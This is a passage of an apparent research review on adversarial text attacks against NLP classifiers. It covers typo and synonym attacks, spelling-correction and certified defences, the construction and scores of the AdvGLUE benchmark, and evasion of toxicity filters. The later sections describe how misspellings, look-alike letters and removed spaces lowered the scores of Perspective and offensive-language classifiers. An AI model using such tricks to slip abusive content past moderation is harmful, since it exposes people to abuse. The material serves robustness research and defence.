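Training on one attack can protect against another without the reverse being true. At p = 0.5, training on the full shuffle raised tagging accuracy under the inner shuffle from 70.53% to 74.23%, but training on the inner shuffle didn't improve accuracy under the full shuffle. This makes sense because every inner shuffle is also a possible full shuffle.

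The attack groups fit the tagging results better than the entailment results. On entailment at p = 0.8, training on full shuffling raised accuracy with missing vowels from 41.00% to 69.45%, although the two attacks belong to different groups. This was slightly better than training on all the other attacks together. Training on full shuffling also lowered accuracy on joined words from 69.14% to 50.94%.

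A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect is still better off, on average, training on a mixture of attacks. The results are also a good reason to test with many attacks. A developer who trained and tested an entailment model only on the full shuffle would see accuracy double but miss the drop in accuracy on joined words.

### Can artificial errors prepare a model for real ones?

Belinkov and Bisk's translation models did poorly on human errors when trained only on artificial ones. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got a better result on recorded human errors by training with a milder and more varied mixture of artificial errors. They left each training word unchanged 60% of the time and otherwise deleted, inserted, replaced or swapped letters, with a 10% chance of each.

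With errors in 39% of the German words, the BLEU score for translation into English rose from 12.49 to 23.34. The score on clean text fell only from 34.20 to 33.53. The French score rose from 11.48 to 19.43 and the Czech score from 16.64 to 18.91.

Training with deletions helped most. Deletions alone raised the German score to 17.39, while replacements alone lowered it slightly. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Belinkov and Bisk's because Belinkov and Bisk used neither deletions nor insertions. This explanation fits Belinkov and Bisk's finding that about a third of the natural German errors they examined were missing letters.

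The mixture made almost no difference to translations of Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that misspellings are not especially common in those posts. More of the difficulty comes from new words, slang and shortened forms such as "catho" for the French "catholique", which random letter edits don't imitate.

### Does retraining on TextFooler's examples work?

The evidence for retraining is weaker when the attacker searches for the model's weaknesses. When Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples, its after-attack accuracy on MR rose to 18.7%, and TextFooler had to change 21.0% of the words in a sentence, up from 16.7%. But they called the experiment preliminary, and Morris and colleagues found no significant gain over five random seeds.

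Morris and colleagues saw robustness vary considerably between seeds, and even between stages of the same training run. They suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement. Jin and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so the averaged result is safer to rely on. Either way, the practical difference is small, since a BERT with 18.7% after-attack accuracy still misclassifies more than four in five sentences under attack.

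These results are compatible with the large gains on Zéroe, where a model trained on keyboard typos is tested on more keyboard typos. TextFooler instead runs a new search for the retrained model's remaining errors. Its saved examples also include at most one altered version of each training sentence, so they cover very little of the space it can search.

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) let an attacker try every permitted one-letter edit to a film-review sentence. BERT's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 45.8%, and repeated rounds of adversarial training raised it only to 47.0%. Against two edits, the training lowered accuracy from 24.6% to 20.2%. The retrained models made few errors on their training examples but remained vulnerable to attacks on new words.

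### Correcting the spelling first

Pruthi and colleagues had more success with a separate network that guesses the intended words before BERT sees the text. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so swapping inner letters makes no difference to it. It reads the whole sentence and predicts each correct word from a list of 10,000. When it can't identify a word, the system can do one of three things:

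- pass the word on unchanged
- consult a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words
- substitute a neutral word, "a"

The table shows how often each version got words wrong when every eligible word contained an error, and how accurate BERT was on that version's output. The attacker could add, drop, swap or mistype letters inside words of four letters or more.

| Treatment of unidentified words | Words wrong | BERT, no attack | BERT, one edit | BERT, two edits |
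|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction network | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Second network | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Neutral word | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral word gave the best protection even though it left more words wrong than the second network did. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. They make every permitted misspelling of a word and count how many different inputs reach the classifier:

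sensitivity = average of (number of distinct inputs / number of misspellings)

If 100 misspellings produce 30 different inputs, the attacker has 30 chances to find one that causes an error, but far fewer if most of the misspellings turn into the neutral word "a". For BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when the system passed unidentified words on, 14.7% when it used the second network, and 11.3% when it used the neutral word.

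The defence can lower accuracy when the unidentified words matter. In a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases, it replaced some correctly spelled names with the neutral word, which lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0%.

It also works much worse on errors unlike those it was built for. When Keller and colleagues used it to restore sentences attacked with Zéroe, it did poorly on most of the attacks. Their own system, BERT-Defense, restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences perfectly on most attacks, without training on any of them. On the inner shuffle, the network used by Pruthi and colleagues did equally well because it ignores the order of inner letters. BERT-Defense first uses edit distance to estimate which dictionary words each string could have come from. It then hides one word at a time, uses BERT to predict which words fit the context, and multiplies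 the two sets of probabilities.

BERT-Defense's mistakes are harder to spot, because it tends to produce a sensible sentence with the wrong meaning. It restored "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" as "a large dog running in some grass". Changing two dogs to one could change the correct label of an entailment pair. Keller and colleagues measured only how well BERT-Defense restored sentences, so its effect on a classifier's accuracy is unknown.

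### A guarantee against typos

A defence that survives one search for damaging typos may fail against a better search. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) allowed one typo in every word of a sentence, as long as the word's first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions under this rule. On six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, BERT averaged only 35.3% accuracy under attack when defended by the typo-correction network from Pruthi and colleagues.

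Their alternative makes most of those versions identical before BERT reads them:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words and link any two that could become the same string through a typo. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut".
2. Put linked words into groups, and represent each group by its most frequent member.
3. Replace every word in a text with its group's representative. Treat a misspelling as the most frequent word it could have come from.
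4. Fine-tune BERT on texts written this way.

Larger groups of words remove more typos but also more meaning. If every word were in one group, typos would do no harm, but the text would be useless. Jones and colleagues therefore merge groups only when the gain in stability outweighs the loss of information, using a weight they tuned on film reviews.

For 66% of the sentences in SST-2, the film-review task, every permitted combination of typos produces the same encoded text. Most of the rest have only a few possible encodings, so a program can test every one. The resulting figure is the exact share of sentences that BERT classifies correctly under every permitted combination of typos. The other figures below come from a limited search, so a stronger attack could lower them.

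| System | Average accuracy, no attack | Average accuracy, typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with the correction network | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with grouped words | 76.1% | 71.3% (exact) |

The guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy by about 10 points on average and by more on entailment, where BERT fell from 84.6% to 69.1% on MultiNLI. It covers only the edits that Jones and colleagues specified. A separate set of groups, built for shuffled inner letters, kept average accuracy at 81.4%, compared with 15.7% for unprotected BERT. But neither version covers look-alike letters or inserted symbols, Zéroe's two strongest attacks.

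### Certified bounds for word swaps

Grouping doesn't work for synonyms. When Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, linked words that were neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

They used interval bound propagation instead, which calculates a range that must contain the model's output for every permitted combination of swaps. For each coordinate j of a word's embedding φ, it finds the lowest and highest values among the permitted words w:

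ℓⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ

It then calculates the lowest and highest values that each later layer could produce. For example, a made-up model might give each word a score of 2x − y, where x and y are the word's two coordinates, and classify a review as positive if the score is above zero.

| Permitted word | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| nice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
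| decent | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The method records only that x lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and y between 0.1 and 0.5. The lowest score these ranges allow is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, which is above zero, so no permitted swap can change the answer. The true minimum is higher, at 0.9, because no real word has both x = 0.6 and y = 0.5. If the threshold were 0.8 instead of zero, the method would fail to certify a text that was safe.

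These gaps grow from layer to layer, so Jia and colleagues also trained the models to keep the worst-case loss low. The table gives results for a convolutional network on IMDB and, on SNLI, a simple model that adds up word embeddings. The true accuracy under the worst permitted swaps lies between the two figures for each dataset.

| Training | IMDB, genetic attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, genetic attack | SNLI, certified |
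|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| With random swaps added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| On the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Checking 1,000 IMDB reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. Training on the bound lowered ordinary accuracy from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. The guarantee depends on the list of permitted words, which came from a modified version of the genetic attack's rules. If a listed swap changes the correct label, the training teaches the model to ignore a real difference.

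*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applies the same technique to character and synonym substitutions. Jones and colleagues give its certified result on SST-2 as 74.9% when an attacker can replace up to three characters but can't insert or delete any.

Larger models are the main obstacle to certifying robustness. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds grow exponentially with the number of layers, which makes them too loose to use with BERT. Its method certifies 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews, about seven percentage points more than the next-best method on each.

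### Models without a tokeniser

Even if the tokeniser causes much of the damage, replacing it with single-character input is not enough to make a model robust. Pruthi and colleagues found that one chosen edit lowered a character-level network's accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%, while a similar word-level network fell only from 79.2% to 58.6%. The word-level network treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, whereas the character-level network receives a different input for each one, which gives the attacker more to choose from.

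Another approach is to turn the text into an image, so that look-alike letters produce nearly the same input. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, a model that processes text this way. PIXEL was more robust than BERT to most of the Zéroe-based attacks tested on SNLI and tagging. Its advantage was especially clear in tagging text with look-alike letters. These results come from a single run of each model.

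Recent research extends the idea of reading text as pixels to models that generate text. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) proposes it as a defence, and *MIXAR* (2026) scales it to 477 million parameters and several writing systems. As more English letters were replaced with look-alikes, the MIXAR model lost accuracy more gradually than models with tokenisers, both at predicting a passage's last word and at answering simple questions. The paper also warns that a model that reads pixels may inherit the weakness of image networks to small pixel changes.

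## How does AdvGLUE combine many attacks into one benchmark?

AdvGLUE is a fixed test of 4,978 items covering five language tasks. Its items come from 14 methods, ranging from misspellings and synonym swaps to sentences that people wrote to fool a model. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced it as a companion to the GLUE tests. A developer can train a model once on GLUE's data and then compare its scores on the ordinary and adversarial versions of the same tasks.

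### Toolkits and fixed test sets

A toolkit such as TextAttack runs new attacks on each model a developer gives it. This measures that model's accuracy under attack, but usually nobody reads the altered texts before they count as successful attacks.

TextFlint (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is one of two toolkits from 2021 that offer more kinds of test. It has 20 general alterations, such as typing errors and back-translation, 60 alterations designed for particular tasks, and 16 attacks based on TextAttack. Only the attacks query the model. The other alterations are the same for every model, so Gui and colleagues could also publish 6,903 ready-made test sets, which makes TextFlint partly a fixed test.

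In *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) combined alterations and attacks with existing test sets and with "subpopulations", parts of a dataset where a model may do badly, such as very short reviews. In a trial with a sentiment-analysis team at Salesforce, they ran 172 tests and found the team's model did worse on 12 of them, by up to 18%.

A fixed set of examples lets people check every label once and test all models on the same texts. But examples made to fool one model can make another look more robust than it is, as Si and colleagues' tests with TextFooler showed. Wang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping only examples that fooled several models.

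### CheckList, StressTest and ANLI

AdvGLUE takes some of its items from tests that already existed. One source is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. It borrows from software testing the idea of checking one ability at a time, such as handling negation or the order of events. It has three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers.
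- An invariance test makes a change that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

AdvGLUE uses CheckList's tests of time and negation. CheckList produces many examples at once by filling in blanks in templates. One template about changes over time gives "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." RoBERTa got 11.0% of these examples wrong, BERT 18.8%, and three commercial services between 36.6% and 42.2%.

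The second source, StressTest, comes from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). Naik, Ravichander and colleagues studied the errors of a leading entailment model and wrote rules to generate more examples of the same kinds. One set tests arithmetic, such as whether a model can infer that Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement if he has 350 pounds. The model that scored highest on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, with 74.2%, got only 21.2% of the arithmetic pairs right, worse than the 33% expected from guessing. Another set adds "and true is true" to the end of a hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so it can't change the correct label, but it lowered the same model's accuracy to 47.2%.

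ANLI, the third source, contains entailment pairs that people wrote while testing them against a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. Other people then checked the label. For a passage about the assassination of a Mexican journalist, one writer added the hypothesis that another individual "laid waste to" the journalist. This follows from the passage, but the model labeled it "neutral".

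Nie and colleagues ran the process in three rounds. The writers faced a BERT model in the first round and groups of RoBERTa models in the second and third, each trained on the examples from earlier rounds. In the first round, about 18% of the writers' attempts produced an error that other people confirmed, compared with 8% to 9% in the later rounds.

Wang and colleagues call these sources and Jia and Liang's misleading sentences about Wikipedia paragraphs "human-crafted". Only ANLI's examples were written freely by people, since the other three sources rely on templates or rules.

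### From 14 attacks to 4,978 items

AdvGLUE covers five of GLUE's tasks:

| Task | What the model decides | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 1,420 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 422 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 968 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another (yes or no) | 304 |
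| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral, using MultiNLI | 1,864 |

Wang and colleagues built the set as follows:

1. Take texts from GLUE's development sets, using all of SST-2 and RTE and samples of 1,000 from the larger tasks.
2. Train three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
3. Attack each surrogate with five word-level methods and three that rewrite sentences. The word-level methods are TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and CompAttack, a white-box attack that combines the kinds of edit used by the others. The sentence methods are SCPN, a white-box attack called T3, and AdvFever, a set of 23 rewriting templates.
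4. Keep an example only if it also fools the other two surrogates.
5. Discard word-level examples with more than 15% of their words changed. For sentence-level attacks, keep the examples that an automatic score rates closest to the originals.
6. Show each remaining example to five crowd workers. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.
7. Add examples from the four existing sources and from two "distraction" methods. One adds phrases such as "and true is true", and the other adds random web addresses and user names.
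8. Publish about a tenth of the examples and keep the rest hidden as the test set. Developers submit their models for scoring.

Before judging any altered texts, workers had to label at least 17 of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Of the 100 people who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 but only 33 for MNLI.

The examples added in step 7 skipped the filters in steps 4 to 6, because Wang and colleagues considered them valid by design or already checked. These examples make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or 35%. Some of their labels may be wrong. Naik and colleagues had three people check 100 of the number pairs, and at least two of the three agreed with the automatic label for 91.

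### Following TextFooler through the filters

On SST-2, TextFooler succeeded on 95.38% of the sentences that the surrogates had originally classified correctly, averaged over the three models. After filtering, the figure was 8.97%. The paper's appendix shows where the examples went, as a share of all TextFooler's successes:

| Filter | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Must fool the other two surrogates | 63.56% | 36.44% |
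| No more than 15% of words changed | 11.06% | 25.38% |
| At least four of five workers agree | 10.56% | 14.82% |
| The agreed label is the original one | 5.43% | 9.39% |

Nearly two-thirds of the examples failed because they did not fool the other models. These examples could still be valid, since a sentence can keep its meaning and fool only one model. TextFooler's stopping rule makes it especially likely that an example will fool only one model.

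The limit on changed words doesn't directly test validity either. Changing one word can reverse a review's meaning, as swapping "hardly" for "just" did, and replacing four words with good synonyms can leave the label correct.

The workers saw only about a quarter of TextFooler's successes and accepted 37% of those. If that rate held for all the successes, TextFooler's valid success rate on SST-2 would be about 35%, not 9%. This estimate is rough because the examples that reached the workers were not typical. The 15% limit had removed the heaviest rewrites, but the transfer filter may have favored alterations that change the correct label, since all three surrogates may rightly change their answers on those.

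### Were 90% of the examples invalid?

The paper's appendix doesn't support the abstract's claim that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the original meaning or misled the human annotators. The table shows what happened to the successful word-level examples, averaged over the five attacks.

| Task | Removed automatically | Removed by workers | Kept | Workers' rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
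| SST-2 | 77.6% | 12.0% | 10.4% | 53% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 13.6% | 5.6% | 71% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 13.1% | 9.5% | 58% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 12.5% | 5.4% | 70% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 68% |

The last column gives the share of examples that workers rejected out of those they were shown. About 90% or more of all examples were discarded, but workers rejected only 10% to 14% of the total, and most of the rest were never shown to them.

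The workers' verdict was still poor, since they rejected more than half of what they saw on every task. Part of this comes from the strict voting rule. On unaltered text, a qualified worker gave the correct label 89.2% of the time for SST-2 and 80.4% for MNLI. If p is that accuracy and workers make mistakes independently, the chance that at least four of five are right is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p)

This implies that about 9% of ordinary SST-2 film-review sentences and 25% of ordinary MNLI pairs would fail the same test. The actual rejection rates of 53% and 71% are much higher, so the attacks must have caused most of the rejections.

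On SST-2, workers rejected 63% of the examples they saw from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which relies mainly on spelling changes. Wang and colleagues rate TextBugger the most effective and valid attack overall, although T3 produced more surviving examples on SST-2 and QNLI.

Some doubtful examples remain in AdvGLUE. In one QQP pair printed in the paper, the second question asks about learning MMA (mixed martial arts) at 24. The attack appears to change the first question from "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now ask the same thing, but the label is still "not equivalent", so the models that answered "equivalent" seem to be right.

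The paper also reports human accuracy of 85% to 92% on the filtered examples, depending on the task. That figure comes from picking one of the five workers at random and comparing that worker's answer with the majority's. An example was kept only if at least four of the five agreed, so the expected accuracy can't be lower than 80%, and the figure is not an independent measure of how well people do on the test.

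### The 2021 scores

Wang and colleagues tested six pretrained models, all in their "large" or "xxlarge" versions. Each score is an average over the five tasks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |

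Every model scored more than 30 points lower on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. ELECTRA had the best GLUE score but the second-worst AdvGLUE score, and BERT did worse than guessing on all five tasks. The AdvGLUE scores depend heavily on how the examples were selected, as well as on how easily each model fails.

### Why BERT scores below chance

Suppose two models each misread 300 of the same 1,000 altered texts, with 150 errors in common. They are equally robust. If a researcher builds a test from the first model's 300 errors, the first model will score 0% and the second 50%. In general, if A is the model used for selection and B is another model,

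B's accuracy on the test = 1 − P(B is wrong | A is wrong)

The score therefore depends on how far B's errors overlap with A's, as well as on how many errors B makes.

ANLI gives a clear real example. These are the accuracies of two models that Nie and colleagues trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI:

| Model | Round 1, written against BERT | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
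|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

BERT scores zero by design, because the writers targeted that same model and the test contains only examples it got wrong. In the later rounds, BERT scores higher than RoBERTa, although RoBERTa does better on SNLI and MultiNLI.

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that absolute scores on tests built from a model's errors don't show how capable a model is. Any model that makes even a few errors would score zero on a test made from them, and very similar models would also do badly. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that such tests give developers a bad incentive, since a new model can top the rankings by making different errors instead of fewer.

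Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect with 18 models. They used AFLite, which trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of each text and removes the texts that most of them classify correctly. They filtered the data with each model in turn and tested all 18 on the remaining texts. A stronger filtering model made the test harder for nearly every model. When they filtered with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, although most had scored between 80% and 90% on the full set.

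Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was used as the filter, and none rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. In addition, the filtering favoured texts whose labels the original annotators had disagreed about. AdvGLUE's voting rule protects against this last problem, at least for the 65% of items that went through it.

AdvGLUE's scores for BERT and RoBERTa are biased downward, as ANLI's are, because most of the items had already fooled closely related models. The scores aren't zero because Wang and colleagues tested newly trained copies with different random seeds. Using three surrogate models reduces the bias less than it might, because two of them are based on RoBERTa.

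Wang and colleagues respond to this objection by pointing to ELECTRA. Nobody selected items for fooling ELECTRA, but it scored 8.5 points lower than RoBERTa, which suggests that the examples exploit weaknesses that different models share. In principle, this is much better evidence than BERT's score. But ELECTRA's low average comes entirely from two tasks, RTE (23.03%) and MNLI (14.62% and 20.22% on its two halves). It matched or beat RoBERTa on the other three.

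ELECTRA's score of 23% is strange for a yes-or-no task, because reversing every answer would give it 77%, close to DeBERTa's 79%. ELECTRA may share a strong bias with the surrogates, but a mix-up in its label coding could produce the same pattern, and the published scores don't show which explanation is right.

T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa provide steadier evidence. None of them was a surrogate, and each lost between 31 and 34 points, so they must share many of the surrogates' errors. An attacker's success rate against DeBERTa could still differ from the 39% implied by its score of 60.86. AdvGLUE left out most altered texts because they didn't fool all three surrogates, and DeBERTa would probably get more of those right. However, a new attack aimed at DeBERTa itself could push its accuracy much lower.

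### Which alterations did the most damage?

The table breaks down accuracy by the source of the items. Each figure is an average over the tasks that the source covers.

| Source | Items | BERT | ELECTRA | RoBERTa | T5 | ALBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 431 | 42.0% | 43.1% | 56.5% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| TextBugger | 933 | 32.0% | 45.1% | 57.2% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 74.9% |
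| BERT-ATTACK | 324 | 45.2% | 48.0% | 60.5% | 64.6% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
| SememePSO | 496 | 45.9% | 46.3% | 49.8% | 59.8% | 70.4% | 65.3% |
| CompAttack | 362 | 33.9% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 62.5% |
| Sentence rewriting | 672 | 44.9% | 43.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 63.8% | 57.4% |
| Distraction | 1,013 | 24.2% | 33.3% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 49.1% | 47.2% |
| CheckList | 303 | 16.3% | 32.2% | 37.8% | 69.0% | 45.6% | 45.1% |
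| StressTest (numbers) | 194 | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.4% | 23.2% | 39.7% | 52.1% |
| ANLI | 193 | 13.5% | 26.9% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 26.9% | 22.8% |
| Jia and Liang's sentences | 57 | 10.5% | 52.6% | 35.1% | 52.6% | 43.9% | 54.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to the human-crafted items. ANLI was the hardest source for four of the six models, and none of the six reached the 33% accuracy on it expected from guessing. But ANLI and the number pairs only appear in MNLI, which has three possible labels, while most other sources also cover tasks with two, where guessing is right more often. Many of the human-crafted items also test reasoning rather than resistance to a change in wording. For example, a model may fail an item because it can't compare 350 with 750, not because someone altered a text it had classified correctly.

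Wang and colleagues also list typos among the most effective word-level attacks. That was true for BERT, but DeBERTa scored highest on TextBugger's typo items, at 74.9%. DeBERTa beat BERT by 43 points on these items and by 23 on TextFooler's synonym items, so newer models had improved more on misspellings than on synonyms.

The distraction items are surprisingly hard. When Ribeiro and colleagues added random web addresses and user names to tweets, RoBERTa's answer changed only 7.4% of the time. On AdvGLUE's distraction items, which also include the "and true is true" phrases, RoBERTa got more than half wrong. The three surrogates had misclassified every distraction example printed in the AdvGLUE paper, so Wang and colleagues probably drew these items from successful attacks, though they did not apply the later filters to them.

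Small differences in score between sources mean little. In the set based on Jia and Liang's sentences, one item is worth nearly two percentage points. CheckList's 303 items come from templates, so a model that misreads one is likely to misread many others like it. This may be why T5 scored 69% on them and DeBERTa only 45%.

### Did robust training methods help?

Wang and colleagues also tested three training methods that others had proposed for making models more robust or more accurate:

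- SMART, by Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, penalises a model if a tiny change to the word embeddings alters its output, and also limits how much each training step can change the model's answers.
- FreeLB, by Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, searches for damaging changes to the embeddings in several small steps and trains the model on the changes from every step.
- InfoBERT, introduced in *InfoBERT* (2020), uses information theory to limit how much irrelevant detail from the input reaches the model's internal representation.

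| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Change in AdvGLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | – |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | +3.50 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | +0.26 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | −4.17 |
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | – |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | −3.39 |

The results are weak, and the team had no obvious reason to make the methods look bad, since it included co-authors of all three. SMART and FreeLB were mainly meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues say that they were not studying security.

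Even SMART's gain is doubtful. It comes mostly from RTE, the smallest task, where RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.39% to 70.39%. The overall score gives each task equal weight, so the 304 RTE items count for as much as the 1,864 MNLI items. SMART lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on both halves of MNLI and on SST-2, where it fell from 58.52% to 50.92%. Wang and colleagues also tried many settings for SMART and reported the best result, but they describe only one setting for plain RoBERTa.

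FreeLB's average combines larger gains and losses on individual attacks. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 37.8% to 66.9% on CheckList items and from 35.1% to 64.9% on Jia and Liang's sentences. Although FreeLB trains a model to withstand small changes to its word embeddings, it lowered accuracy on four of the five word-level attacks, including a drop from 60.5% to 52.9% on BERT-ATTACK's items.

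## Do these attacks resemble what real people do to text?

AdvGLUE mixes misspellings with synonym swaps, but researchers disagree about which of them a real attacker would use. Eger and Benz argue that people who send spam or post abuse will insert symbols, mistype a name ("Hilter" for "Hitler") or respell a word by its sound. An attacker needs a dictionary or a set of embeddings to find a damaging synonym. The attacker also needs knowledge of the training data or the model's inner workings, or unlimited access to its predictions, none of which ordinary users have.

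Zhang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think misspellings are useful mainly for training models and pose little threat to a real system, because people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words. A reviewer of the Zéroe paper defended word-level attacks differently, pointing out that they leave the text clean and so show that a model can fail even in normal conditions. That argument holds even if nobody carries out such an attack.

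### Misspelled abuse and Google's Perspective

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested Google's toxicity scorer soon after its launch in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*. They took nine phrases from its demonstration website and misspelled the abusive words or separated their letters, trying different changes until the score dropped. The original phrases scored between 79% and 91% for toxicity, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%. In a comment about climate change, writing "idiiot" for "idiot" lowered the score from 84% to 20%.

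The test supports Eger and Benz's claim that misspelling takes no expertise, but nine hand-picked successes don't show how often such changes work. Attackers also sometimes have more access than Eger and Benz assume. The website scored any phrase a visitor typed, and publishers could show commenters their scores as they wrote. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019) assumes a more limited attacker, who sees only which posts get flagged and can study public datasets of labelled comments.

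The published misspellings soon stopped working. *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks* (2018) reports that using a program to clean up the text before scoring restored the toxicity scores. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023) reports that two of the altered phrases scored 0.88 and 0.86 when retested on Perspective in 2022, slightly higher than the unaltered phrases had in 2017. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) also found high scores for Hosseini and colleagues' altered texts. However, fixing known misspellings doesn't protect a system against new ones.

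### Simple and elaborate attacks on offensive-language classifiers

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, compared simple changes with a more elaborate word-replacement attack. Their five targets were two classifiers built on BERT, a combination of older networks, a list of offensive words, and Perspective. The elaborate attack tries its changes on a different classifier and never queries its target. Its strongest replacements come from embeddings trained on 8.5 million deleted tweets that automatic classifiers had missed. Rusert and colleagues expected many of these tweets to contain wording people used to avoid detection, although users may have deleted some for other reasons.

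The five systems originally caught 54% to 69% of the offensive tweets in one set. The elaborate attack lowered these figures by 11 to 46 percentage points. VIPER's look-alike letters lowered them by an average of 37 points, but only by 7 once the systems converted odd characters to ordinary ones. An attack based mainly on removing spaces lowered the combined networks' score by 64 points, and splitting the text back into words reduced the drop to 33.

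The easiest changes to make are therefore often the easiest to undo. But only the simple attacks faced defences designed for them, so the comparison favours the elaborate one. Rusert and colleagues suggest retraining classifiers on newly deleted tweets but did not test this. Their attack also wasn't purely synonym replacement, since some of the replacements were misspellings that people had used.

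Crowd workers checked 50 altered tweets. By majority vote, 31 kept their full meaning, 17 kept part of it and two lost it. The workers found 70% of the altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals.

### A benchmark built around attackers' goals

*Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have confused four uses of adversarial text: exposing security problems, testing models on unusual input, explaining their decisions and supplying training data. Someone attacking a filter mainly wants to get a message through with its meaning intact and in few attempts, and cares less about keeping the changes small and fluent. The paper cites security research which found that people promoting illicit goods online used simple tricks, not the elaborate methods developed in computer vision.

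Chen and colleagues also object that most attack papers use film reviews and entailment pairs, which have little to do with security. Their benchmark, Advbench, has ten datasets covering misinformation, fake or unverified product reviews, toxic language, spam and sensitive information. The attacker sees only the model's decision, not its confidence. They used BERT to compare earlier attacks with ROCKET, their own set of simple spelling changes and distracting words. The table shows success rates and average queries for three of the datasets. The last column gives human judges' scores, out of 2, for how well toxic texts kept their meaning.

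| Attack | Toxic tweets | Computer-written reviews | Enron emails | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
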